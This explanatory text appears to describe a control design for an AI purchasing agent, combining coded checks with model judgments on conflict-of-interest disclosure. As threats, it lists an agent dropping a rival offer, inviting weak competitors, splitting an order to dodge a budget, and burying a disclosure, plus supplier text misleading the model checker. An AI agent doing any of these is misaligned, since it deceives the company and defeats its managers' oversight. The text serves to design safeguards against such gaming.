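Some suppliers will send a letter instead of filling in a form. A model can extract the price and delivery date from the letter, which saves typing, but the supplier should confirm both before they are used in the comparison, in case the model misread them. If the letter promises delivery in "two to three weeks", the supplier has to name the last possible day.

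The agent shouldn't supply any fact that could make its own choice look better. If it compiled the list of offers, it could leave out D and make A pass. Taking the offers from the portal prevents this. The agent could still invite only weak competitors, so the company should also decide which suppliers to invite. Similarly, if the program compared each order separately with the $12,000 budget, the agent could split a $20,000 purchase into two orders, so the program has to use the money left after all earlier orders.

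Checking disclosure requires both a program and a model. Suppose the register shows that the purchasing director owns 10% of supplier A. The program can check that the manager received a message before approving the order, and that the message names the director and the 10% stake. If the register shows no tie, the program can pass the order without a message. Without the register, the program couldn't determine whether a missing message was a breach. Shergadwala describes this problem with conditional rules.

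A message could contain both facts and still hide them in a long paragraph about chair fabric. The model therefore judges only whether a manager who read the message would understand that the director stands to gain from the order. *Sapien* (2026), a system for enforcing policies on agents, uses model checks in this way. The model receives only the text it needs, and its answer can only narrow what the coded rules already allow. Even if the supplier's text led the model to a wrong yes, the budget, deadline and Pareto checks would still apply.

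If the model rejects a message, the agent can rewrite it, but a person should decide after two attempts to limit false acceptances. The company could also have a person read every message about a large order, since no one would otherwise notice if the model wrongly accepted one.

A program can't always detect that a fact is missing. If nobody has entered the director's stake in the register, the program will find no tie and pass the order without a disclosure. To guard against this, the company would need the staff involved to confirm their register entries before the order goes out.
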